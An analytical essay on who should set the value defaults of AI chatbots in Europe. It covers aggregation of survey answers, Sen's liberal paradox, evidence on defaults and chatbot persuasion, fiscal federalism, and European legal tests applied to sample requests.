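Votes for and against leave out how far apart people are. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, combine graded answers instead, by looking for the single value system with the smallest distance from everyone's. For one question, the distance is

U = (Σ w_i |x_i − s|^p)^(1/p),

where x_i is country *i*'s score, w_i is its weight, and *s* is the compromise. The weights can be equal or proportional to population. The constant *p*, which is at least 1, controls how much more a large disagreement matters than a small one.

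Take five countries with equal weights and scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9.

| p | Compromise | Sum of the distances | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Towards infinity | 5 | 16 | 4 |

With *p* = 1, the best compromise is the median, which is 2 here. Moving the compromise up from 2 would bring it closer to two countries and further from three, so total disagreement would rise. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this the utilitarian solution because it minimizes total disagreement. The country at 9 could move to 4 without changing the result, which suits a union that wants its default to be where most of its members are.

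With *p* = 2 the compromise is the mean, 17/5. Doubling a disagreement now quadruples its penalty, so the country at 9 pulls the result towards its answer. Under this idea of fairness, every country's answer should have some influence, in proportion to the country's weight.

As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the compromise is halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this egalitarian and connect it with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. The country at 9 is now 4 steps from the compromise instead of 7. But the other four are further from it than when the compromise was at 2, and the three in the middle have no influence. The weights no longer matter either, so Malta would have as much influence as Germany if it held an extreme view.

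The label "utilitarian" depends on an assumption about how harm grows with disagreement. If each extra step away from a country's view does equal harm, minimising total harm gives the median. If the seventh step does more harm than the first, as seems likely for a default that people find offensive, a utilitarian might choose the mean or something closer to 5. The choice of *p* is therefore partly a guess about how people feel and partly a moral view about whose disagreement should count.

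How values are combined also affects whether a country can gain by exaggerating. If the country at 9 claims to be at 10, the median stays at 2, but the mean rises to 3.6 and the halfway point to 5.5. People answering today's surveys have no reason to exaggerate, but they might if they knew their answers would set a chatbot's values.

Someone must also decide how a chatbot should act on the resulting number, because the formula does not specify this. Given a middling score on whether same-sex couples are good parents, a chatbot could put two mothers in a few of its stories, ask the teacher first, or always offer a choice.

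### The same method on European answers

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries, using three questions from the European Values Study. One asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. They measured a country's preference for "religiosity" as the share of people who call religion important, and its preference for "permissiveness" as the share who don't. The other two ask whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The researchers scored these answers from −1 to 1, separately for the religious and the non-religious.

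This is very little information about a country, and it is meant as a simplified illustration, not an analysis of European values. The label "permissive" is especially loose. In Estonia, for example, only 26% of people count as religious, fewer than in Germany. Yet non-religious Estonians, who are classed as permissive, score −0.23 on same-sex parents.

The results still show how much the rule of addition can matter:

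| Weighting | p | Preference for religiosity | Same-sex parents, as the religious judge them | Same-sex parents, as the non-religious judge them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal countries | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| Equal countries | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| Either | Towards infinity | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

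With *p* = 1 and every country weighted equally, the consensus leans very slightly towards religiosity over permissiveness and is negative about same-sex parents. When countries are weighted by population, it leans towards permissiveness and is positive about same-sex parents, though only barely among the religious. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute this to the influence of large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain. Two developers could therefore use the same survey answers to build models with opposite defaults, and both could honestly call their models European.

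At the egalitarian extreme, both weightings give 0.580, exactly halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. This suggests that these two countries alone determined the figure. The choice of countries can therefore matter as much as the formula. Georgia is not in the EU, and leaving it out would probably change the compromise a good deal.

The egalitarian rule works even worse for individuals. A large survey will almost always include somebody at each end of a ten-point scale, and the compromise will then be 5.5 whatever everyone else thinks. When Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the values of 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy, all five values tied for this reason. The utilitarian rule, which takes the median, can instead leave out the view of a large minority. About 45% of the residents considered leadership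 relevant to a plan for the municipality to take charge, but the utilitarian consensus recorded no connection between the two because 45% is less than half.

### Letting countries form groups

If no single compromise suits everyone, there could be several. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let countries form groups, each with its own value system. Every country has a tolerance, a limit on how far it will concede. Two countries become neighbours if the distance between them is smaller than both their tolerances. This must hold both for their views on divorce and same-sex parents and for the weight they give to religiosity and permissiveness.

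The countries then adjust in rounds. Each one moves a little towards its current neighbours, while a second force pulls it back towards its own original answer. For a single score, the rule is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + ε Σ (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + α(t) u_i′(x_i(t)).

The sum covers *i*'s neighbours at round *t*, and ε is a small constant. The function u_i measures how satisfied the country is, and its slope u_i′ always points back towards the original answer. This pull is stronger on values that the country considers more important, and the step size α(t) shrinks over time. The distances between countries are recalculated after each round, so a country can lose or gain neighbours. Eventually each connected group settles on one position. If all its members care equally about the question, that position is their mean.

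With the scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 and a tolerance of 1.5, four countries agree on 2 and the fifth stays at 9. With a tolerance of 0.5, only the two countries at 2 group together, which leaves four groups. With a tolerance of 9, all five countries agree on 3.4. Every country except the one at 3 is closer to its group's score when there are two groups than it is to the single compromise of 3.4.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 36 countries, using the same three survey questions. When they set the tolerance so that a quarter of the distances between pairs of countries fell below it, the countries formed 11 groups. When half of the distances fell below it, there were two groups, one mainly Eastern European but also including Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly Western European. When three quarters fell below it, there was only one group.

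The number of value systems depends on the tolerance, which is how much each country is assumed to be willing to concede. The researchers gave every country the same tolerance and derived it from the distances in the data rather than by asking the countries, so the result does not by itself show that Europe has two value systems. They also report that countries are much more satisfied with several agreements than with one. We would expect that, since an agreement among fewer countries can stay closer to each one's values, and a separate value system for every country would satisfy them all completely.

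The published rule also doesn't enforce the limit on concessions, because it compares countries' current positions with each other and not with where they started. Suppose five countries start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with a tolerance of 1.5. Each is within 1.5 of the next, and if they move in small steps they all end up at 3. The countries that started at 1 and 5 have moved by 2, although neither was willing to move more than 1.5.

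One statement about the two groups looks wrong. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the more religious group rates both divorce and same-sex parenting higher than the more permissive group does. They give these scores:

| Group, under the paper's labels | Same-sex parents (religious / non-religious) | Divorce (religious / non-religious) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers permissiveness | −0.62 / −0.38 | −0.37 / 0.15 |
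| Prefers religiosity | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.54 |

The country data in the earlier paper by Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest the opposite. Georgia, where 94% count as religious, has negative scores on both subjects among both the religious and the non-religious. Denmark, where 24% do, has only positive scores. A failure to reverse the scale for same-sex parents, on which a low number means agreement, would not explain the scores for divorce. Most likely, the labels are swapped and the higher scores belong to the mainly Western group. The number of groups doesn't depend on the labels, but a developer who copied the table as printed could give each group of countries the default meant for the other.

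Even with the right labels, two defaults for Europe would have the same problem as a count of countries. The calculation treats each country as one unit, so an Italian who sees having two mothers as ordinary would get a default that suits more traditional countries. The method can also group individuals, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues did with 876 people from the Dutch energy consultation. At the tightest tolerance they got 45 groups, one large and many with a single member, for whom a group default would be much the same as a personal setting.

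### Sen's liberal paradox

Personal settings seem to avoid most of these difficulties, because each person chooses their own and there is nothing to add up. But people also care about what others read and hear. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that giving people a protected sphere of choice can then conflict with something everyone wants.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious at the time for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

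| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but enjoys the thought of Prude having to read it even more. Now try to find the best outcome:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. Prude prefers nobody, so that is better than Prude reading it.
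2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's own business. Lewd prefers to read it, so that is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

Sen showed that no rule for social choice can meet three conditions together. The rule must work for any set of preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares (the *Pareto principle*), and let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes. For some sets of preferences, meeting the last two conditions makes every outcome worse than one of the others, so there is no best one.

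Two teachers could have the same kind of preferences about a story with two mothers. The more traditional teacher might prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it to a class herself, with her own comments, than have her colleague read it. Her colleague might like to read it, but would like it even more if the traditional teacher did.

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied that liberalism does not imply a general right to make choices that affect the welfare of others. Prude minds what Lewd reads, so Lewd's reading would not be protected and the conflict would disappear. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box". It would protect people only when nobody objected to their actions, so it would offer nothing to minorities or to anyone who wanted privacy. Sen's argument is stronger, because somebody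 objects to almost every way of presenting a family, and a right that lapses whenever somebody objects would hardly ever apply.

Another reply keeps the protected spheres and limits the Pareto principle by ignoring people's preferences about what others do in private. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it instead. This reply is attractive when the preferences are as meddlesome as these. It is harder to apply to parents' preferences about what a teacher reads to their children, because parents can reasonably say that this is their business.

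Prude and Lewd could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. Both prefer this to what happens if each uses their rights, and neither loses a right by agreeing. But the deal would be hard to enforce, because Prude would be tempted to pretend to read, and checking would intrude on the private sphere that the rights protect.

The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the problem's setup. In his view, rights remove some choices from society's control rather than rank outcomes, and society then decides only what is left. This removes the contradiction, although Prude and Lewd may still end up with an outcome that both like less than another. An AI system with floors and user settings works roughly like this, since the provider adds up people's opinions only to choose a default, which a user can reject.

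Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on finding the right rule than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, there would be no paradox. But this relies on people changing, and a provider has to choose a default for the users it has now.

All these replies assume we know whose choice something is. That is easy to tell when one adult reads a novel alone. But a classroom story involves the teacher who asks for it, the children who listen, their parents, and perhaps a ministry that pays for the chatbot, and any of them could claim the choice.

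## Which level has the best claim to set the default?

The teacher, the parents and the ministry could each claim the right to choose the story, but usually none of them will choose it. The teacher will type a short request and read out whatever comes back. So the default determines what most children hear, unless people readily change defaults they dislike.

### Do people change defaults?

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Some European countries count people as donors after death only if they sign up (opt-in), while others count everyone who has not objected (opt-out). In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups in an article that *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) calls seminal. Under opt-in, 12% of Germans and 4% of Danes counted as consenting, compared with more than 99% of Austrians and 86% of Swedes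 under opt-out. Germans and Austrians surely don't differ that much in their views on transplants.

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people could change the default with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. The effort of one click can hardly explain so large a gap. People may also take a default as a recommendation, or feel that changing it means giving something up. A teacher might likewise assume that a chatbot's first story is a normal bedtime story.

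The gap between countries is less impressive than it looks, because Austrians were counted as consenting if they did nothing. Later studies counted donations instead. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which could be due to chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, partly, it seems, because people believed the new rule had already met the need for organs.

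The Netherlands switched in 2020 and asked every adult to register a choice. As Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report, 34% now have a yes on the register, 31% a no, and 11% leave the decision to someone else. The other 24% have the entry "no objection", which is what the register records for people who don't reply. When someone in that last group could have donated, the family refused more than half the time. Overall consent was about 34% before the change and 36% after, a difference that could be chance. (The published comparison has these two figures the wrong way round, but the yearly totals show which is which.)

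The new default greatly changed the Dutch register but hardly changed what happened in hospitals, where staff still asked the family. A chatbot acts on its default without a second step like this, and a teacher who has no objection to the story will not ask for another. I therefore expect changing a story default to have a large effect, as it did on the register, rather than a small one, as in the hospitals, though nobody seems to have measured this.

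A default could also change what people think. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans discussed obscure political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of an older GPT model. Their choices moved towards the model's slant, often even when they supported the other party. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a similar result from a Cornell University team. People who wrote short essays with slanted writing suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

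These experiments put the topic in front of people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let 3,160 American voters use a chatbot for whatever they liked. For some, it argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The first effect was probably small mainly because 40% of that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics.

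A slanted default on a subject that users rarely raise will therefore change few adults' minds. But none of these experiments involved children or stories. Stories can make a kind of family seem normal or strange without arguing for anything. A default also matters even if it persuades nobody, because it determines whether a child with two mothers hears about a family like hers.

### What each level can achieve

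We can estimate how well a default set at each level could fit people's wishes. Suppose that person *i* in country *c* would like the model to behave in a way that we can place at x_ic on some scale, and that a default *d* costs this person (x_ic − d)². Let m_c be the average in the country and *m* the average across the union. If the whole union gets the default *m*, each person's distance from it has two parts:

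x_ic − m = (x_ic − m_c) + (m_c − m).

When we square this and average over everyone, the product of the two parts cancels out, because people's distances from their own country's average sum to zero. So

average loss = within-country variance + between-country variance.

National defaults, set at each m_c, remove only the between-country variance. Individual settings can remove both. Take a between-country share of 15%, somewhat above the 9% estimated for Western Europe, and set the total variance to 1:

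| Arrangement | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| One default at the union's average | 0.85 + 0.15 = 1 |
| A default for each country at its own average | 0.85 |
| A setting for each person | 0 |

National defaults thus achieve 15% of the possible improvement, but they also make many people worse off. In the earlier divorce example, people in country A answered 3, 5, 7 and 9, and people in B answered 1, 3, 5 and 7. Replacing a common default of 5 with 6 in A and 4 in B lowers the average loss from 6 to 5, but it moves the default away from four of the eight people, the two most traditional in A and the two most permissive in B.

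A common default at a distance *b* from the union's average adds *b*² to the loss. A default 0.39 standard deviations away adds 0.15, as much as national defaults would remove. A provider whose model leans towards Scandinavian views might therefore reduce the loss as much by moving its one default to that average as by building 27 versions.

Personal settings help even if few people use them. If 15% of users, with typical views, chose their own settings under a common default, the average loss would fall to 0.85, the same as under national defaults that nobody changed. A smaller share could achieve the same result if the people furthest from the default were the most likely to change it.

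The 15% is an assumption, and the true share may be higher because it varies by subject and survey answers contain noise. But it would have to exceed 50% before differences between countries accounted for most of the loss. A more serious problem is that the calculation requires data on what people want from a chatbot, and surveys mostly measure opinions on subjects like divorce or adoption.

### Oates's theorem without the town

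Economists use much the same reasoning to decide which level of government should provide parks or police. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) summarises Wallace Oates's 1972 result. If a good is no cheaper to provide on a larger scale, and one area's provision doesn't affect people elsewhere, local provision is at least as good as central provision. Each town can choose the amount its residents want, whereas the central government provides the same amount everywhere.

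Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that this depends on a standard assumption that everyone within a jurisdiction consumes the same amount of the good. Neighbours who disagree about how big the park should be still share one park, so the town is the smallest unit that can have its own.

Neighbours can get different answers from the same chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) points out that a provider can adapt a model to a user without retraining it, and *Offscript* (2025) lists four ways in which leading providers already do this: custom instructions, chat history, themes or styles, and personal details. When variety is this easy to provide, Oates's reasoning supports treating each person, rather than each town or nation, as a separate jurisdiction. Anyone who wants the default set at the national level therefore needs a different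 argument.

One such reason is that people sometimes share an answer. When a teacher reads a story aloud, 25 children hear the same one, so they share it, as people share a park. But the natural unit in that case is the class, or perhaps the school. For a national exam or a government information service, it would be the nation.

Effects across borders are another reason to choose a higher level. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate in which local provision is better when these effects are weak, and central provision when they are strong.

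### The case for a European default

The argument from equal treatment goes as follows:

1. A provider that serves a whole union should treat its users alike unless they differ in a way that matters.
2. The country a child lives in does not matter to how a story should treat her family.
3. So the default should be the same everywhere.

The equal-treatment argument concerns the standing of the child with two mothers, not how many listeners approve. It therefore survives the objection that an identical default does not treat people alike if it suits Swedes much better than Bulgarians. It is a good argument against a default that includes her family in Stockholm and hides it in Kraków. It is a much weaker guide to how often two mothers should appear, since one story in ten and one in fifty could both treat her with respect. Equal treatment therefore supports a floor more clearly than a uniform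 default. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a parallel result in economics, finding that a common minimum that local governments can add to is the most efficient system for a range of cases in which people care about solidarity.

A minority cannot outvote the majority in its own country, so a default set by that majority may leave the minority out. A European body is better placed to prevent this because it does not answer to any one national majority. Yet a European majority could neglect minorities too, and the views of Muslims and Orthodox Christians are already further from the models' answers than those of most Europeans. Under a common default, they could not find a better one by moving to another member state. The best reply is that a European body should protect minorities through rights, as the Court of Justice did in the Hungarian case, rather than by asking what most Europeans prefer.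 Minority protection therefore also supports a floor.

Cross-border effects matter when one country's default harms people in another and its own voters have little reason to care. Suppose a government had chatbots tell its citizens that part of a neighbouring country belonged to them. The neighbours would have good reason to object but could not vote that government out. Velez and colleagues found that slanted answers change few minds, but they studied a subject that people rarely raised. A territorial dispute could come up daily, so slanted answers about it might have more effect. The argument is strong for some subjects, but not for a family's bedtime stories, which hardly affect anyone abroad.

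### The case for national defaults

The most familiar argument for setting the default nationally is democratic authorisation. Somebody has to choose the default, people should be able to vote out whoever does, and national elections let them. No European can vote out the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. However, Europeans also elect the European Parliament, and no national electorate has voted on how a chatbot should tell stories. In practice a ministry would decide. Supporters can answer that voters already hold ministries responsible for textbooks, and that a school chatbot is similar. That seems right for schools, but the right to choose textbooks does not give a government a general right to choose what adults read at home.

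National authorisation might also increase trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), talking to a chatbot lowered people's agreement with a misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When researchers first warned people that the chatbot was biased against their party, the drop was only 0.86. Bulgarians who thought a chatbot had Swedish values might similarly discount what it told them about vaccines. The experiment tested party, not nationality, so this is only a possibility.

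Self-government, one of Follesdal's two grounds for preferring a lower level, does not depend on which level would choose best. If a community has a claim to run its shared affairs, and the way it brings up children is one of them, then it should set the default for children's stories. Most disagreement lies within countries, but a nation does not need shared values to have this claim, because people who agreed about everything would not need to vote. Alesina and colleagues conclude that national identity is a bigger obstacle to European integration than cultural differences, which suggests that many people care who decides even when their tastes are similar. A company that builds the Polish average from a survey into a model may therefore give Poles a better fit without giving them self-government.

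The argument from law is the strongest of the three but covers the least. Laws differ between countries, people rely on chatbots for legal information, and they could lose money or custody of a child if an answer is wrong. So a model should by default explain the law of the user's country. It doesn't have to share the values behind that law. It can tell a couple in Kraków that two women cannot marry in Poland, and then write their daughter a story about two mothers. Some laws do restrict what a service may say, and a provider then has to comply with them or challenge them, whatever default it prefers.

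### Gabriel on domestic and global principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers a similar choice, between the principles of one society and principles for the world. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that nobody has to impose on anyone else, rather than to find the true morality, which people with reasonable but conflicting beliefs would not all accept.

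He starts at the national level, where an AI system could follow the principles of justice that its own society endorses, provided those principles have the right kind of support. But he gives three reasons why this works only up to a point. Some societies support practices that oppress people. Groups with different but decent moralities still come into conflict. And AI may be hard to divide into national versions, just as the internet kept many of its original design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it.

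Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people in different cultures could accept for their own reasons, and considers human rights the best candidate. He admits that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI should do in ordinary cases, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He also cites a comparison of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, such as transparency and fairness, but interpreted them differently.

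Gabriel's third reason has weakened since 2020, because providers now localise models and let users personalise them. His first reason has not weakened, and the Hungarian law is a good example of a national rule that needed an outside limit. But the limits he proposes would not determine which parents appear in a story. His position is best read as support for minimum standards set above the national level, with room for domestic principles within them.

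Gabriel also discusses a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a girl with two mothers, a Catholic parent or a busy teacher would probably reject a default that left any of them out. They would also want the default to be easy to change. Gabriel himself tentatively suggests that people in this position would value human control of AI.

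### The case for leaving it to each person

Autonomy is one reason to favor individual settings. Adults are entitled to decide what to read, a personal setting lets them do so with little effort, and one person's setting doesn't change anyone else's chatbot. The variety of values within countries is another reason, because 85% of the loss in the calculation disappears only when people get their own settings.

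The step about leaving everyone else alone is the easiest to attack, because some requests plainly affect others, such as one for a leaflet that spreads lies about a neighbour. A floor can deal with many of these requests. Counting every objection to what others read would be a mistake, since Sen showed how little freedom that would leave.

Children are a harder case because an adult has to choose the settings for them, and adults may disagree. Parents already choose a six-year-old's books at home, so it makes sense for them to choose the chatbot's settings there too. At school, a teacher who followed one family's settings would impose them on 24 other families. Autonomy gives the teacher no special right to decide for those families. Her authority comes from the school, and a state school's authority comes from the public.

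The other common worry is that personal settings will leave people hearing only opinions they already hold. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that seven of nine models used more validating language when they had personal information about the user. They did not consistently accept the user's framing of a problem more often, so personalization may affect tone more than substance. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. With only 83 participants, the one statistically significant difference was between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots.

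These results partly support the worry, but moving the choice up to the national level would not remove it. National defaults could separate opinion by country, and a single European default could make everyone's opinions more alike. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that today's chatbots cause both problems, reinforcing users' beliefs and flattening cultural differences. They propose showing several distinct voices side by side, but call for studies of how people would use such a system.

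Kirk and colleagues anticipated much of this debate in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They list the benefits and risks of personalised models and propose a three-tier policy framework, in which users adapt a model within limits set by organisations and by national or supranational authorities. They assumed that such models would soon be feasible, and providers have since built them. The arguments so far support dividing control in this way more than giving it all to one level. But the framework does not settle where the limits should lie or how the model should behave for someone who has never adapted it.

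### Could the model take no side?

A fourth position is that a model should stay neutral until someone asks it not to, because no provider has a mandate to favour one European view of the family and a neutral default would favour none.

As with Claude's default of balanced information, this is easier for a question about abortion than for a story. But even when answering questions, a model meant to be neutral can shift people's opinions. The neutral version in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues declined to take a stance on 76% of the items in a political test. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the topics were so obscure that people's party loyalties gave them little guidance. The facts may also have favoured one side, in which case a model could avoid the effect only by leaving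 them out.

In a story, each apparently neutral option gives someone a reason to object:

| What the model does | A reason to object |
| --- | --- |
| Always writes about a mother and a father | Other families appear only on request |
| Sometimes includes two mothers | Some parents want to raise the subject themselves |
| Mentions only "the grown-ups" | No child hears about a family like her own |
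| Matches how common each family type is | Someone must choose the country or union to match |
| Offers several versions | The teacher must choose, and may see the list itself as taking a side |
| Asks who should be in the family | Every teacher must answer a question that few wanted |

Asking the teacher comes closest to neutrality, especially if the question is open and doesn't list types of family. But many teachers would reply "anyone", and the model would still have to choose. Similarly, about a quarter of adults in the Dutch register ended up with the default entry even though the government had asked everyone. A provider therefore can't avoid having a default, though it can make that default less partisan.

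### Who decides for people who never choose?

Individuals have the best claim to change the default in private use, but they cannot set it for people who express no preference, so the choice is between the union and the nation. The benefit of national defaults shrinks as more people use personal settings. If 40% of users with typical views used them, national defaults would reduce the remaining loss from 0.60 to 0.51. This gain is modest, and a provider would have to decide which country's default applies to a Pole living in Lisbon. Minorities would also depend more on the majority around them. For private use, a common default that is easy to change seems the better choice.

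In state schools, however, a national or local authority has the better claim to set the default, because children share the story, an elected government is responsible for what they learn, and families cannot each have their own setting. A minimum standard should still stop that authority from leaving out some of the children in the class. National defaults also become more attractive on any subject where the between-country share is far above 15%, provided that what people want from the chatbot differs as much as their survey answers do.

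Someone still has to write a common default, and at present the provider does. The democratic argument against letting a Polish ministry decide for adults at home applies more strongly to a company, because Poles cannot vote it out.

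## What would the legal tests say about real requests to an AI?

A provider that must write one default for all of Europe could borrow the tests European judges use to divide authority between Europe and its individual countries. No court has ruled that these tests govern a model's values, so applying them to a chatbot is only an argument by analogy.

### Five questions in order

The people who write a value specification could put five questions to each kind of request:

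| Question | Legal model | If the answer is yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a floor apply? | The ruling against Hungary's 2021 law | The floor holds in every country and for every user |
| Does the law of the user's country bind here? | States' room to make their own rules above the floor | The model follows the law and tells the user what it has left out |
| Is there a European consensus? | The margin of appreciation | The default follows the consensus everywhere |
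| Does the answer affect anyone besides the user? | The "scale or effects" part of subsidiarity | Someone who answers to those people should set the default or share the decision |
| Can the user decide? | The right to private life | The user's choice replaces the default |

The floors come first because a national law can itself fall below one. If the second question came first, a model in Hungary would have had to treat every story about two mothers as harmful until parliament changed the law this October. The order therefore shows which laws a provider should challenge, but a provider that ignores one still risks a fine until a court agrees that the law is invalid.

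The second question is whether the law restricts the AI's answer, not the act the user is asking about. For example, every country bans burglary, but novels about burglars are legal.

### The teacher's story

The Strasbourg judges ruled against Lithuania for labelling fairy tales about same-sex couples as harmful, and the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for a broader ban. By analogy, a model should not refuse to write a story, or add a warning to it, because it has two mothers. Under the first question, the model should clearly write such a story if the teacher asks for one, even where an education ministry has told the chatbot to show only families with a mother and a father. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, however, the ministry's instruction would normally take priority.

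The teacher could still get into trouble under national law. In 2024 Bulgaria's parliament voted to ban the promotion of "non-traditional" sexual orientation in schools. The Hungarian ruling gives opponents of such a law a strong argument, but the Court's reasoning began with the internal market, and a rule that covers only schools has less to do with that. A chatbot with information about such a law should give it to the teacher, because she could lose her job over the story.

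The test is less helpful if she doesn't say who should be in the family. Most European states recognise same-sex couples, so there is a consensus that such couples deserve recognition, but not on how often they should appear in stories for six-year-olds, because states don't legislate on that. The fourth question favours the school or the authority that runs it. That authority may not exclude two mothers altogether, but the test doesn't specify how often to include them.

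### Assisted dying at home and abroad

Suppose a terminally ill Hungarian asks whether a doctor may help them die in Hungary, and whether they could go abroad instead. Providers generally bar their models from helping someone in a crisis to kill themselves. Asking about a legal medical procedure is different from asking for a method, but the model should still watch for signs of immediate danger.

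Dániel Karsai challenged Hungary's ban on assisted dying. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The human condition and physician assisted dying* explains that the ban also applies to Hungarian nationals abroad, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Karsai v Hungary* (2024) reports that even people who only help with the arrangements can face prosecution. None of this obviously prohibits explaining the law, so the model can say that Hungary bans assisted dying and that Belgium allows euthanasia under certain conditions.

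The fourth question brings in a risk the user may not have thought to ask about, which is that their sister might be committing a crime if she books the journey. An answer that mentioned only the Belgian rules would be accurate but could still put her in danger.

The test is much less clear about an AI agent that does the sister's job by filling in a clinic's forms and buying the train tickets. Doing these tasks looks more like help than giving an explanation does, but a criminal court would have to decide whether it counts as help, and whether the user, the provider or nobody is responsible.

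There is no European consensus on assisted dying, and the laws are changing. In August 2026 France's Constitutional Council approved a law permitting it, as Euronews' *France upholds assisted dying law, strikes under 15s social media ban* (2026) reports. Patients qualify if their condition is incurable and causes unbearable pain, according to Henley's *France’s ‘aid in dying’ law comes into effect after constitutional approval* (2026). A model with older training data might tell a French patient that such help is a crime. A value specification should therefore require the model to check the current law, rather than list the countries that allow assisted dying.

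### Abortion information in a restrictive country

A woman in Malta, which bans almost all abortions, asks a chatbot where she could legally have one abroad. The closest precedent is *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992). Irish courts had forbidden two counselling organisations to tell pregnant women about clinics in Britain. The Strasbourg judges accepted that Ireland could aim to protect the unborn, but found that the ban violated freedom of expression because it applied regardless of a woman's age, health or reasons for seeking an abortion. The judges also noted that the counsellors had explained the options without recommending abortion, and that women could find the same information elsewhere.

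By analogy, a floor protects factual information about legal clinics abroad, and the model should give it. EU market law offers weaker support. In *Grogan* (1991), the Court of Justice held that abortion is a service where it is legal. But it also held that Irish students who handed out clinics' details could not rely on the freedom to provide services, because they had no connection to the clinics. A chatbot provider usually has no such connection either, though it could argue that the chatbot is itself a service.

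The answer is less clear if the woman wants to end the pregnancy at home. Polish law, for example, punishes people who help a woman have an illegal abortion, though not the woman herself. Telling her which warning signs mean she should go to hospital is medical advice any doctor might give, but detailed instructions for ordering pills could count as help.

If she asks whether she *should* have an abortion, we can't answer the fourth question without first taking a side on abortion. People who believe that a foetus is a person will say that the answer affects somebody besides the user, while others will say it affects only her. In the Irish case of 2010, the judges avoided taking a side by leaving the matter to Ireland, but a provider can't refer it to a state during a conversation. Probably the best it can do is follow the Dublin counsellors, who explained the options and left the decision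 to the woman.

### A text denying a genocide

A user might ask an AI for an article arguing that the Armenian genocide never happened. A Swiss court convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek in 2007 for calling the genocide an "international lie". In 2015 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. Turkey, by contrast, has prosecuted writers for acknowledging the killings.

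The Strasbourg judges have generally refused to protect Holocaust denial, partly because of the history of the countries that ban it and partly because such denial implies hatred of Jews. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public denial of certain genocides when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. A minimum rule against an AI writing hateful denial is therefore easy to defend. National laws differ on denial that doesn't incite hatred.

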